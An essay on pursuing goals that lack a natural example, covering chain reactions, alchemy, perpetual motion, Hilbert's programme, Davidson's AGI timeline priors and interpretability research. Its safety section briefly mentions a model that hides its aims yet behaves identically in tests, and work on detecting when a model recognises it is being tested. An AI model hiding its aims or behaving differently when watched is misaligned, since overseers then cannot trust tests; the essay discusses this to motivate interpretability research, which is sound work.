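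In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reasons. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and a successful hit could release more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei repel protons, and nearly all the protons lost their energy without splitting anything, so the process used far more energy than it released.

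Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and was annoyed. That autumn he thought of a way around the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, and so on.

Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on k, the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes. Each original reaction leads to an average of k^n reactions in the nth generation. After 1,000 generations, the reaction has fallen to about 0.004% of its original rate if k is 0.99, but has grown about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. A very small improvement can therefore turn a failure into a success, and results just below the threshold of k = 1 may look almost as hopeless as results far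 below it.

Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, although he didn't know of any element that would work. He tested several without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to suggest withdrawing it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were preparing to publish their discovery that uranium hit by neutrons produces barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. In January 1939 Szilard sent the Admiralty a telegram asking it to disregard his letter.

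Experiments that spring showed that each split uranium nucleus releases more than two neutrons on average. Fermi's team in Chicago then built a large pile of uranium and graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split further nuclei. On 2 December 1942 the pile sustained a chain reaction. Nine years had passed since Rutherford's speech, and for more than five of them Szilard could describe precisely what he needed but had no material that fit the description.

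Nuclear chain reactions had already occurred in nature, though nobody knew this in 1933. In 1972 French scientists noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235, the form that splits most easily, than usual. They found that chain reactions in the ore had used up the missing uranium-235 around two billion years ago. At that time uranium-235 made up more than 3% of natural uranium, and groundwater slowed the neutrons, as graphite did in Chicago. Uranium-235 now makes up only 0.7%, because it decays faster than the more common form, so an ordinary deposit couldn't sustain a chain reaction today.

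### Gold

Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead and other cheap metals into gold. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) traces the attempt back to Zosimos of Panopolis, around AD 300, and notes that Isaac Newton was still practising alchemy some fourteen centuries later. The alchemists had no example of one metal turning into another. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* suggests that the similar density of lead and gold may have encouraged them, though gold is about 70% denser.

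Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because they used chemical reactions, which rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the number of protons in the nucleus. A gold nucleus has 79 protons and a lead nucleus has 82. A chemical reaction typically involves a few electronvolts of energy per atom, whereas knocking a proton out of a nucleus takes millions, more than any furnace could supply.

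Physicists found in the early twentieth century that radioactive decay turns some elements into others, and then learned to cause such changes themselves. According to Jowett, researchers at Harvard made gold in 1940 by bombarding mercury with fast neutrons, and a team at Berkeley made tiny amounts from bismuth about forty years ago. Gibney (2025) reports that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had already observed lead turning into gold in an older accelerator between 2002 and 2004.

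In 2025 CERN's ALICE collaboration published measurements of how often lead turns into gold in the Large Hadron Collider, where beams of lead nuclei meet at almost the speed of light. Most nuclei miss each other, but some pass so close that the electric field of one hits the other like a brief pulse of light. The pulse can knock out a few protons and neutrons, and if it removes exactly three protons, the lead becomes gold. The researchers counted the collisions that released three protons and at least one neutron, but didn't detect the gold itself.

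They estimated that the collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei between 2015 and 2018, which together weigh 29 trillionths of a gram. Jowett puts the current maximum for all the experiments at about 280,000 nuclei a second. At that rate, making a gram would take more than 300 million years of continuous running. Most of these nuclei are unstable and would decay within minutes, but they crash into the equipment within tens of milliseconds. The specially purified lead costs more than gold by weight.

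The Wigner Research Centre for Physics says that changing one element into another is far too costly to do on an industrial scale. The alchemists were right that the goal was possible but wrong about the method, and even a working method would not have been profitable. Dreyfus's comparison of AI with alchemy is limited because showing that one method is hopeless is weak evidence that no other method could work.

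### Perpetual motion

Other goals without a natural example have turned out to be impossible. Since at least the twelfth century, inventors have designed wheels that were supposed to turn forever and do useful work. In a typical design, hinged weights swing outwards on the side going down, where their greater distance from the axle gives them more leverage. But that side then has fewer weights, and the two effects cancel out.

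One doesn't have to analyze each design separately. When a weight of mass m falls through a height h, gravity does work mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Lifting it back up takes at least mgh. After a complete turn every weight is back where it started, so the wheel has gained no energy and has lost some to friction. Adding magnets, springs or water doesn't help, because energy is conserved in those too.

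The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, and complained that the search had ruined families. Physicists didn't establish the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s. The Academy was right, but it relied on the mechanics of the time and a long record of failure, which were weaker evidence than we have now.

The planets show that motion can last for billions of years, but not that a machine can run for free. They do no useful work as they circle the Sun, and a machine that took energy from a planet's motion would change the planet's orbit.

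*Newcomb's paper* quotes Beaty's view that Newcomb's mistake about flight shows that "no disproof based upon theory and reasoning alone is 100% trustworthy". That is strictly true of anything in physics, but it makes flight and perpetual motion seem more alike than they are. Newcomb's argument depended on the engines and materials he knew about, and a better engine was enough to defeat it. The argument against perpetual motion applies to every machine, including ones nobody has thought of, and would fail only if one of the best-tested laws in physics were wrong.

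### Hilbert's programme

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a goal is impossible. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the way mathematicians then used sets. In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert tried to rule out such contradictions for good. He wanted to express mathematics as a formal system, in which every proof follows from stated axioms by mechanical rules. He then wanted to prove by very elementary reasoning that the system is consistent, meaning that it can never produce a contradiction. He also expected mathematics to be complete, so that one could prove or disprove every statement.

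The programme had some early success. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, studied the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. In this system one can state, for example, that every number is even or odd:

for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

Presburger proved that the system is consistent and complete, and he gave a method for deciding whether any statement in it is true. This was everything Hilbert wanted, for a small part of mathematics. The system allows 3x to be written as x + x + x, but it has no general way to write x times y. Adding multiplication might have seemed like the natural next step.

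In 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that it couldn't work. With both addition and multiplication, one can use numbers as a code for formulas and proofs, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Gödel used this to construct a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the system proves G.
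2. Then a proof of G exists. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so the system can also prove that this one exists.
3. But G is true only if no such proof exists, so the system has now proved that G is false.
4. The system has therefore contradicted itself. So if it is consistent, it can't prove G, and G is true.

J. Barkley Rosser used a slightly different sentence in 1936 to show that every consistent system of this kind contains a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as a new axiom doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the enlarged system.

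Gödel also showed that such a system, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. The elementary reasoning Hilbert wanted to use seems to fit within ordinary arithmetic, so it can't prove even that arithmetic is consistent. Most logicians take this to rule out the programme in its original form. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he needed a principle stronger than Hilbert had wanted to allow.

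Presburger's result was correct and is still useful, for example in software that checks other programs for errors. But it covered only arithmetic without multiplication, a system too simple for Gödel's argument to apply. Partial results are much better evidence about a goal when they include whatever makes the full problem hard, but in 1929 nobody knew that multiplication was the hard part.

Hilbert's programme was also worth pursuing even though it failed. His question about whether a mechanical method could decide every mathematical statement led Alan Turing to invent the Turing machine, which he used to show that no such method exists.

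### Remembered cases

People have reached one of the three goals in the table that had a natural example and two of the four that did not. This is weak evidence that a natural example makes success less likely, because the seven goals are not a random sample. They are famous, and most of them became famous because of how they turned out.

Newcomb and Rutherford are examples of this bias. Writers still quote them because they dismissed something that soon happened. Hardly anyone remembers the many engineers who correctly told inventors that their machines would not work. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 ideas, and 10 of them later succeeded. If historians remember nine of the successes and nine of the 990 failures, half of the remembered ideas will be successes, although the experts were right 99% of the time.

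The bias can also go the other way. A sceptic who collects stories about alchemists, perpetual-motion machines and late fusion reactors will get a list in which ambitious goals nearly always fail. Estimating a goal's chances from a reference class requires a list of cases chosen without regard to their outcomes.

Several features of the table also don't reflect how research usually goes. No goal with a natural example is listed as impossible, because whatever exists is possible. The table omits goals that lacked a natural example and are still open, such as a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. There must be many such goals, and omitting them makes goals without natural examples look more settled than they are. Fusion and assemblers count as unreached only because of the table's date, and a table drawn up in 1902 would have listed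 flight as unreached too.

As with AGI, whether these goals had a natural example depends on how they are described. If the goal in Rutherford's time was for nuclei to release energy at all, radioactivity was already an example. The Sun is an example of fusion but not of a reactor, and a cell is an example of an assembler only if an assembler may work in water and be limited in what it can build. Someone who knows the outcome can easily choose the description that makes the history fit an argument.

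One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, even if it was hand-picked. The nuclear chain reaction refutes the claim that people can't reach a goal without a known natural example. Aeroplanes refute the claim that engineers have to copy the mechanism of the example they have. Fusion refutes the claim that a good example ensures quick success, regardless of SPARC's results in 2027. To find out how often such goals succeed, one would also have to count the forgotten ones.

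## How years without success should change the odds

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and by 2020 they had failed for 64 years. A sceptic may take this as a sign that AGI is impossible, or at least very far away. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) works out how much such a record should count as evidence. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

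He deliberately ignored everything AI researchers had achieved. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

### An unknown yearly chance

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is evidence about that chance. He compares this to visiting an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. The climate hasn't changed, but the visitor has learned something about it. If she initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1 in 2, she should now put the chance of rain tomorrow at 1 in 12. If she initially put it at 1 in 50, she should lower it only to 1 in 60, because she already expected ten dry days.

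Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible value of an unknown chance of success as equally likely at the start. After n failures in a row, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Counting 64 failed years by 2020, the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But the rule also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, even though the research is the same.

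Davidson therefore lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/X. In the version he mostly uses, these formulas follow:

- After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(X + n).
- The chance that the first n years all fail is (X − 1)/(X + n − 1).
- After n failures, the chance of success at some point in the next m years is m/(X + n + m − 1).

To get the chance of n failures in a row, one multiplies the chances of failing in each year:

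(X − 1)/X × X/(X + 1) × … × (X + n − 2)/(X + n − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (X − 1)/(X + n − 1).

Suppose X is 100, so that the first year has a 1% chance of success. The chance of 64 years of failure is then 99/163, or 61%, so the record up to 2020 is not very surprising. After those failures, the chance of success in the next year falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 164, and the chance of success at some point in the next 16 years is 16/179, or 8.9%.

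How fast the yearly chance falls also depends on confidence in the first estimate. In the general formula, 1/(X + n/v), a larger v means more confidence. If X is 100, 100 years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10. When v is 0.1, the chance drops to 1 in 1,100. Davidson finds that far too large a change, because a century of failure had a fair chance of happening even if the first estimate was right. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

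The table applies the formulas, with v equal to 1, to three people who started with different expectations.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Years of failure to build AGI count heavily against the expectation that it would arrive almost at once, but barely against the expectation that it would take a thousand years. So a sceptic who gives AGI a 1.5% chance by 2036 can't get that figure from the record of failure. She must have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried to build it, and she needs a separate argument for that.

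### Hard or impossible

These figures assume that researchers would eventually succeed if they kept going. Davidson also considers what happens if one starts with some probability, q, that AGI is impossible. If it is, every year is certain to fail. If it isn't, the chance of n failures is F = (X − 1)/(X + n − 1). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that AGI is impossible rises after n failures to

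q / (q + (1 − q)F).

When X is 100 and there have been 64 failures, F is 0.61. Davidson's example starts with q at 20%. The other rows of the table use the same formulas.

| Initial probability that AGI is impossible | After 64 failures | Chance of success in the next 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

A natural example can justify starting near the bottom of this table. Someone who is almost sure that a goal is possible will take a long run of failures as a sign that it is hard, while someone less sure should increasingly suspect that it is impossible. But even someone certain that AGI is possible should put the chance of success in the next 16 years at only 8.9%.

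After 500 years of failure, someone who initially gave a 50% chance that AGI is impossible would raise it to 86%, while someone who started at 1% would raise it to only 6%. Both would agree that, if AGI is possible, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 600.

How much a natural example improves the odds also depends on the chance of success in the first year, 1 in X. If that chance was 1 in 10, lowering q, the initial probability that AGI is impossible, from 20% to 1% raises the chance of success in the next 16 years from 5.9% to about 17%. If it was 1 in 1,000, the same change in q raises the chance only from 1.2% to 1.5%. In that case, success by now was unlikely even if AGI is possible, so the lack of success is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

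With q at 20%, a person who started with a first-year chance of 1 in 10 ends up less hopeful about the next 16 years than one who started with 1 in 100 (5.9% against 6.3%). This is because the person who was more optimistic at first has concluded from the failures that AGI is probably impossible.

In the model, q is the probability that people will never build AGI, however long they try. The brain doesn't justify setting q to zero, because it shows only that general intelligence is possible in principle. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to the report, calls the brain an existence proof of a generally intelligent system but adds in a footnote that non-biological general intelligence might still be impossible. Davidson sets q at 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. Someone persuaded by Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can model the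 mind would still choose a much higher figure.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

The first-year chance affects the answer more than anything else in the model, and the brain's existence doesn't help to estimate it. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year chance | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Most |
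| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

Davidson uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check that the model doesn't predict too many breakthroughs. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the model gives each a good chance, it will predict a technological revolution every few years. Davidson expects an average of fewer than 0.5 such technologies per decade. For the class of technologies that transformed society, he assumes only two comparable events in history. His figure for mathematics has the best data, but he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

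He relies most on ambitious but feasible technologies. "Feasible" here means that a large proportion of experts think the technology will eventually be possible, and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within decades. The supplement lists successes such as these:

- In 1789 leading chemists still doubted Antoine Lavoisier's account of the elements, and by 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev had published his periodic table.
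- In 1927 nobody knew that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins were related.
- Newcomen introduced his steam engine in 1712, and by 1860 steam engines supplied 80% of power in the United States.

The examples took 78 years on average, which would suggest a chance of success in the first year between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. After several adjustments, Davidson settles on about 1 in 300, which gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century of sustained effort and a 4.2% chance between 2020 and 2036. He considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable and calls all his arguments for these figures fairly weak.

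### Successes chosen in hindsight

The supplement lists only successes and leaves out the forgotten failures. Its choice of dates is also a problem, because nobody in 1712 was trying to supply 80% of American power with steam, and nobody in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model of particle physics. Historians can trace a path from each starting date to the later achievement, but AI researchers named their goal in advance and might never reach it.

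*Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges the selection bias and gives two reasons to think it has a limited effect. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field keeps up the effort, and researchers would probably abandon a hopeless goal. Most experts also think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the goals that were achieved. To allow for the remaining bias, Davidson divides the first-year chance of success by three.

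His reasons have some force, but researchers can work on a problem for a long time without success, as they have with fusion power. Most experts on AGI also chose to work on AI, so it isn't surprising that they think AGI can be built. The factor of three is a guess. If the right factor is ten, the first-year chance would be about 1 in 1,000 and the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would be about 1.5%.

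Dividing the first-year chance may also be the wrong correction. Suppose that for every goal on the list there were two others that nobody could ever have reached. A goal chosen at random would then have a two-thirds chance of being impossible. If the first-year chance for a possible goal is 1 in 100, the overall chance is 1 in 300, the same as Davidson's figure. But 64 years without success would then leave only a 2.1% chance of success in the next 16 years, half of his 4.2%, because they would make it more likely that the goal was impossible. If the missing goals were merely harder, lowering the first-year chance, as he does, is the better correction. The brain gives some reason to think it is the right one for AGI. For a goal without a natural example, the correction should probably go partly into q.

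Hindsight can also affect the choice of X. Anyone who chooses a first-year chance today already knows that AGI did not arrive by 2020. If that knowledge leads them to choose a lower figure, and they then lower it again for the 64 failures, they have counted the same evidence twice. Davidson comes close to this when he argues against first-year chances above 1 in 20 because, after the failures, they would imply an implausibly high probability that AGI is impossible. He could answer that he has independent reasons to think AGI is possible and is only checking whether his assumptions are consistent. But knowing the outcome may still have influenced what seemed plausible.

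Davidson suggests two checks that would depend less on hindsight. One is to collect technologies predicted between 1850 and 1920 that seemed wildly ambitious at the time, then count how many arrived. The other is to list what people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and see how well his method would have predicted it.

### Years that could not have succeeded

It isn't clear what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. In 1957 the largest computers held less data than one photograph from a modern phone, and no researcher could have built AGI on them, however lucky. Yet under the model, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. Inventions usually depend on earlier ones, so the chance of success should start near zero and rise as researchers develop what AGI requires.

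The starting date is also open to argument. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 8.9% if one counts from 1956, and 12% if one counts from about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would reduce the chance to 0.2%. Davidson replies that ancient years should count for less than modern ones because technology advanced much more slowly then. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance is between 4% and 5%.

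His answer to the larger problem is that the trials needn't be realistic as long as they give sensible odds for the period of interest. He tested this with a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order, each with its own unknown difficulty. In this model, the yearly chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. When he set it to give the same chance of AGI within a century as the simple model, the two models' yearly chances after about 50 years differed by no more than a factor of about two.

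This is a good answer for the person in isolation, who doesn't know how many steps remain. For all she knows in 2020, only one is left. Someone who has followed the research may know more, and that can change the odds a lot. In Davidson's example, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of solving a single problem by 2036 after 64 years of failure. If researchers have to solve three independent problems and have failed at each for 64 years, the chance that they solve all three is only 0.8% by 2036, but still 22% by 2120.

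### Partial progress

The model's largest omission is evidence of how far researchers have progressed. It counts a year in which they solve half of the remaining problems as a failure, just like a year in which they learn nothing. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, says that the model is unsuitable when we know what fraction of the way to a goal we have come. For instance, we can better predict when a chip will hold a given number of transistors by extending the trend than by counting the years in which chips held fewer.

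Davidson agrees, and offers his result only as a starting point that people should adjust for other evidence. In 2021 he thought some of that evidence would lower the estimate and some would raise it. AI systems still couldn't run a company or do scientific research by themselves, which made AGI in the next few years less likely than the model implied. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. But expert surveys and Cotra's work on the computation needed for AI both suggested higher chances in the coming decades.

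This defence works, but it limits what we can settle with the model. The model is most useful for goals where nobody can say how much work remains. People disagree about whether benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, and someone who thinks the scores do has little reason to rely on a count of years.

### The forecast of 2021 and those of 2026

Davidson based his final estimate on three ways of counting trials. Counting each year as a trial gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in researchers' total years of work gave 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system gave 15%. The estimate from researchers' work was higher than the one from years because he took AI research to be growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than a year in a typical field. The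 computation estimate was higher still because he expected training runs to keep growing quickly. He also gave half the weight in the computation estimate to models that start counting only recently and so include few failures. Combining the three estimates and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible gave 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

Computation grew faster than he had cautiously assumed. GPT-3, the largest system he knew of in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. His cautious forecast for 2036 was a training run costing $100 million at a hundredth of the 2020 price per operation, which would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3. Grok 4 had already used roughly 1,700 times as much in 2025. If each year counts as one trial, researchers made five trials between 2020 and 2025. If each 1% increase in computation counts as a trial instead,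 they made about 750 of the 770 that his cautious forecast implied for the whole period to 2036.

Forecasts made in 2026 are much more optimistic, though they use different definitions:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Programs do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel, 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% by 2100; if so, the median year is 2050 |
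| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", 2026 | One system passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked how likely most of the panel were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave a median year of 2047 on the same condition. The Metaculus dates come from the forecasting website's question list in July 2026, and each combines predictions from more than 1,700 people.

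The Metaculus questions are about specific tests that a system might pass without being able to do most jobs, so their early dates don't directly contradict Davidson's estimate. The institute's definition is about as demanding as Davidson's, but its forecast is still much higher. It gives an 80% chance by 2100, with half of that before 2050, which implies roughly 40% by 2050. Epoch AI puts the figure from Davidson's model at about 11%.

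The main difference is that the forecasters of 2026 could take into account what AI systems had learned to do, while Davidson had deliberately excluded such evidence. The newer forecasts may still be wrong, since experts have often been wrong about AGI, but anyone who prefers the lower figure has to explain why progress since 2020 should count for so little.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project rely least on counting failures. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimate that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If a system could manage 16-hour tasks today and the trend continued, then in about two and a half years its successors would manage tasks that take a person a working year. One would still have to decide whether such a system was an AGI, and whether a trend measured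 mostly on software tasks would hold for other work.

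## Two AI safety goals without an agreed natural example

If AI systems can soon do tasks that take a person a year, people will need to know how those systems work and whether they have the right aims. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI from causing serious harm, have an ambitious goal for each problem. The first is to fully understand how a neural network works. The second, which they call alignment, is to build AI that is more capable than people and keeps human values.

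Nobody has fully understood a large neural network or achieved alignment. No mind in nature fully understands such a network, even its own. Some researchers think humans are a natural example of alignment, but others cite humans as a reason to expect problems with it.

### The case for full understanding

Developers know every number in a neural network and can repeat any of its calculations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can measure and move every atom. Such a physicist still might not understand the weather. Developers likewise might not understand how a network does its task, because training sets the numbers automatically and nobody writes a plan for how the network should do it.

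Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms a neural network has learned, though some have stopped trying to recover them completely. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of complete recovery in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gives his own opinion rather than OpenAI's.

Gao compares understanding a network to using a debugger. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values while the program runs, but she learns little from each attempt. With a debugger, she can see what the program is doing at every step and may immediately discover that several of her assumptions were wrong. Similarly, an honest model and one that hides its aims may behave identically in every test, so researchers would have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

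He also expects AGI to differ greatly from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works can predict which changes would break it. If they only know that it has worked so far, they may get no warning before it fails.

### From 1,500 channels to half a dozen

Gao's evidence of progress starts with a 2022 study of how GPT-2, a small language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The researchers found a circuit, a group of components that together do the task. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels. The researchers didn't try to explain the other main kind of component, the layers of neurons between the heads.

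Gao's team instead trained new models in which most connections have zero strength, so each part interacts with few others. In these sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao says a researcher can often understand one of the circuits completely with a day's work.

To check a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average and see whether the model can still do the task. The 2022 study averaged over sentences of the same type. Gao's team averages over all the kinds of text in the training data, which is a stricter test because an average over similar sentences can retain information that the circuit should have supplied, such as the fact that a sentence is about two people.

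Gao acknowledges that making new models that are easy to interpret, as his team did, may be easier than interpreting an existing model. He also notes that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits, and that researchers have to use weaker metrics because every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest ones they can devise.

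He thinks the field should adopt stricter metrics step by step. But a result on a harder test may look no more impressive than an old result on an easier one, so researchers may not want to publish it.

The fall from 1,500 channels to half a dozen is a useful partial result, and the team intends to keep using the method that produced it. But it is evidence about selected behaviours, and whether it applies to whole models depends on how simple the rest of each model is. The randomly chosen neurons suggest that the rest is not simple. Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" and answers that research is about making big bets with big payoffs. The measured progress supports his case better than the possible payoff does, because a large payoff can't make up for an arbitrarily small chance of success.

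### What the missing 2% may contain

An older dialogue between researchers, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), considers how complete an explanation has to be. A common measure uses the model's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. Researchers replace part of the model with a program that does only what their explanation describes. The share of performance they have explained is then

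(L₀ − L_E)/(L₀ − L_M).

Here L_M is the loss of the original model, L_E is the loss with the explanation in place, and L₀ is the loss when the part's output is an average. An explanation that does no better than the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

By this measure, good explanations of single parts were still far from complete. One participant's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words. An explanation limited to this behaviour recovered 77% of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovered 30 to 40%. Other heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has already appeared, they lead the model to predict "B" after the next "A". Two participants guessed that this simple description would recover only 10 to 20% of what such heads contribute.

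A sceptical participant argued that even a very high score might not be enough for a whole model. If crude guessing has a loss of 7.0, an older model 2.1 and a newer model 2.0, then an explanation of only the older model's abilities would score (7.0 − 2.1)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 98%, on the newer model. Any ability that makes the newer model dangerous could be in the missing 2%. The sceptic roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would only reach the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

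Another participant replied that the difference between the two models probably lies in a few crucial places, where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, researchers can test an explanation in those places instead of averaging over all text. One suggestion in the dialogue was to take a task at which a large model is far better than a small one, give the small model an explanation derived from the large one, and see whether it gets 80% of the way to the large model's score. This test is better for safety purposes because an explanation that covers only grammar would not pass it.

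### Whether the goal is attainable

The leading critical comment under Gao's post asks what full understanding would mean, and considers three answers:

1. A particular person could answer any question about the system without handing the question to another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and nobody can hold it all in mind.
2. A person could answer any single question, given plenty of time. The commenter thinks this is unattainable too. To be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network makes it wrong.
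3. A person could give answers that are uncertain but far more reliable than those of cruder methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. But networks often repair themselves, so that when researchers disable one part, others compensate and the part looks unimportant. Some attention heads also push against the right answer.

The commenter adds that anyone who settles for the third answer has little reason to call the goal ambitious. The commenter also dislikes the argument that people should pursue a probably impossible goal because achieving it would be so good, but likes most of the research and wants it to continue. The two sides disagree mainly about how to describe the goal and how many people should work on it.

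The objection to the first answer is weaker if understanding by a team counts. No engineer knows every detail of an airliner, but its designers understand it between them because it has separate parts that affect one another in a limited number of ways. Most neural networks lack such parts, and Gao's sparse models are an attempt to provide them. The objection about hidden structure is harder to answer. A computer could search the whole network for exceptions, but people would then rely on that search as well as their own understanding.

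### The assumption that people can understand

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state explicitly what the ambitious researchers have to assume. They want explanations that match a network's internal steps as well as its answers. Two pupils may both say that 6 × 7 is 42, one from memory and one by adding six sevens. An explanation of how the second pupil got her answer is wrong if it leaves out the adding, even though it predicts her answer.

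A network's internal steps may use concepts that people don't share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the network relies on it and no amount of translation or teaching would let people understand it. If a network has many important alien concepts, interpretability can't succeed, however good its tools are.

They therefore propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to how a certain class of intelligences behaves, and its weak form is that people can understand most of it. They allow the human interpreter plenty of time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. They leave the class undefined and don't argue that either form is true, but they call on others to state the principle precisely and then prove or refute it.

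The principle resembles the claim that any universal computer can simulate any other, but that claim gives it little support. A person could work through every step of a network's calculation by hand without understanding any of it.

There is some evidence that people can learn new concepts from machines. In 2023, researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and four grandmasters got better at solving chess positions after studying them. So not all superhuman concepts are alien, but many still could be, because the concepts people can learn are the easiest to extract.

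The weak principle may also be too weak for safety. If people could understand 98% of a network's behaviour, the other 2% might include the behaviour they were worried about. Even fully understanding a model would leave questions open, because people usually deal with a larger system in which the model uses tools or works with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such systems can behave in ways that nobody could predict from one model alone, much as markets can produce outcomes that no single trader intends.

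### A more pragmatic aim

Neel Nanda has moved the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind towards a more pragmatic approach. The team picks a concrete problem, such as detecting whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. It tries simple methods first and judges them by whether they help with the problem. It doesn't have to explain the rest of the model, so its work can succeed even if the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is false.

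Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own account partly supports this. They argue that interpreting a network always means interpreting it to some degree of precision, and that the right degree depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model may need much less precision than someone who wants a guarantee that it is safe.

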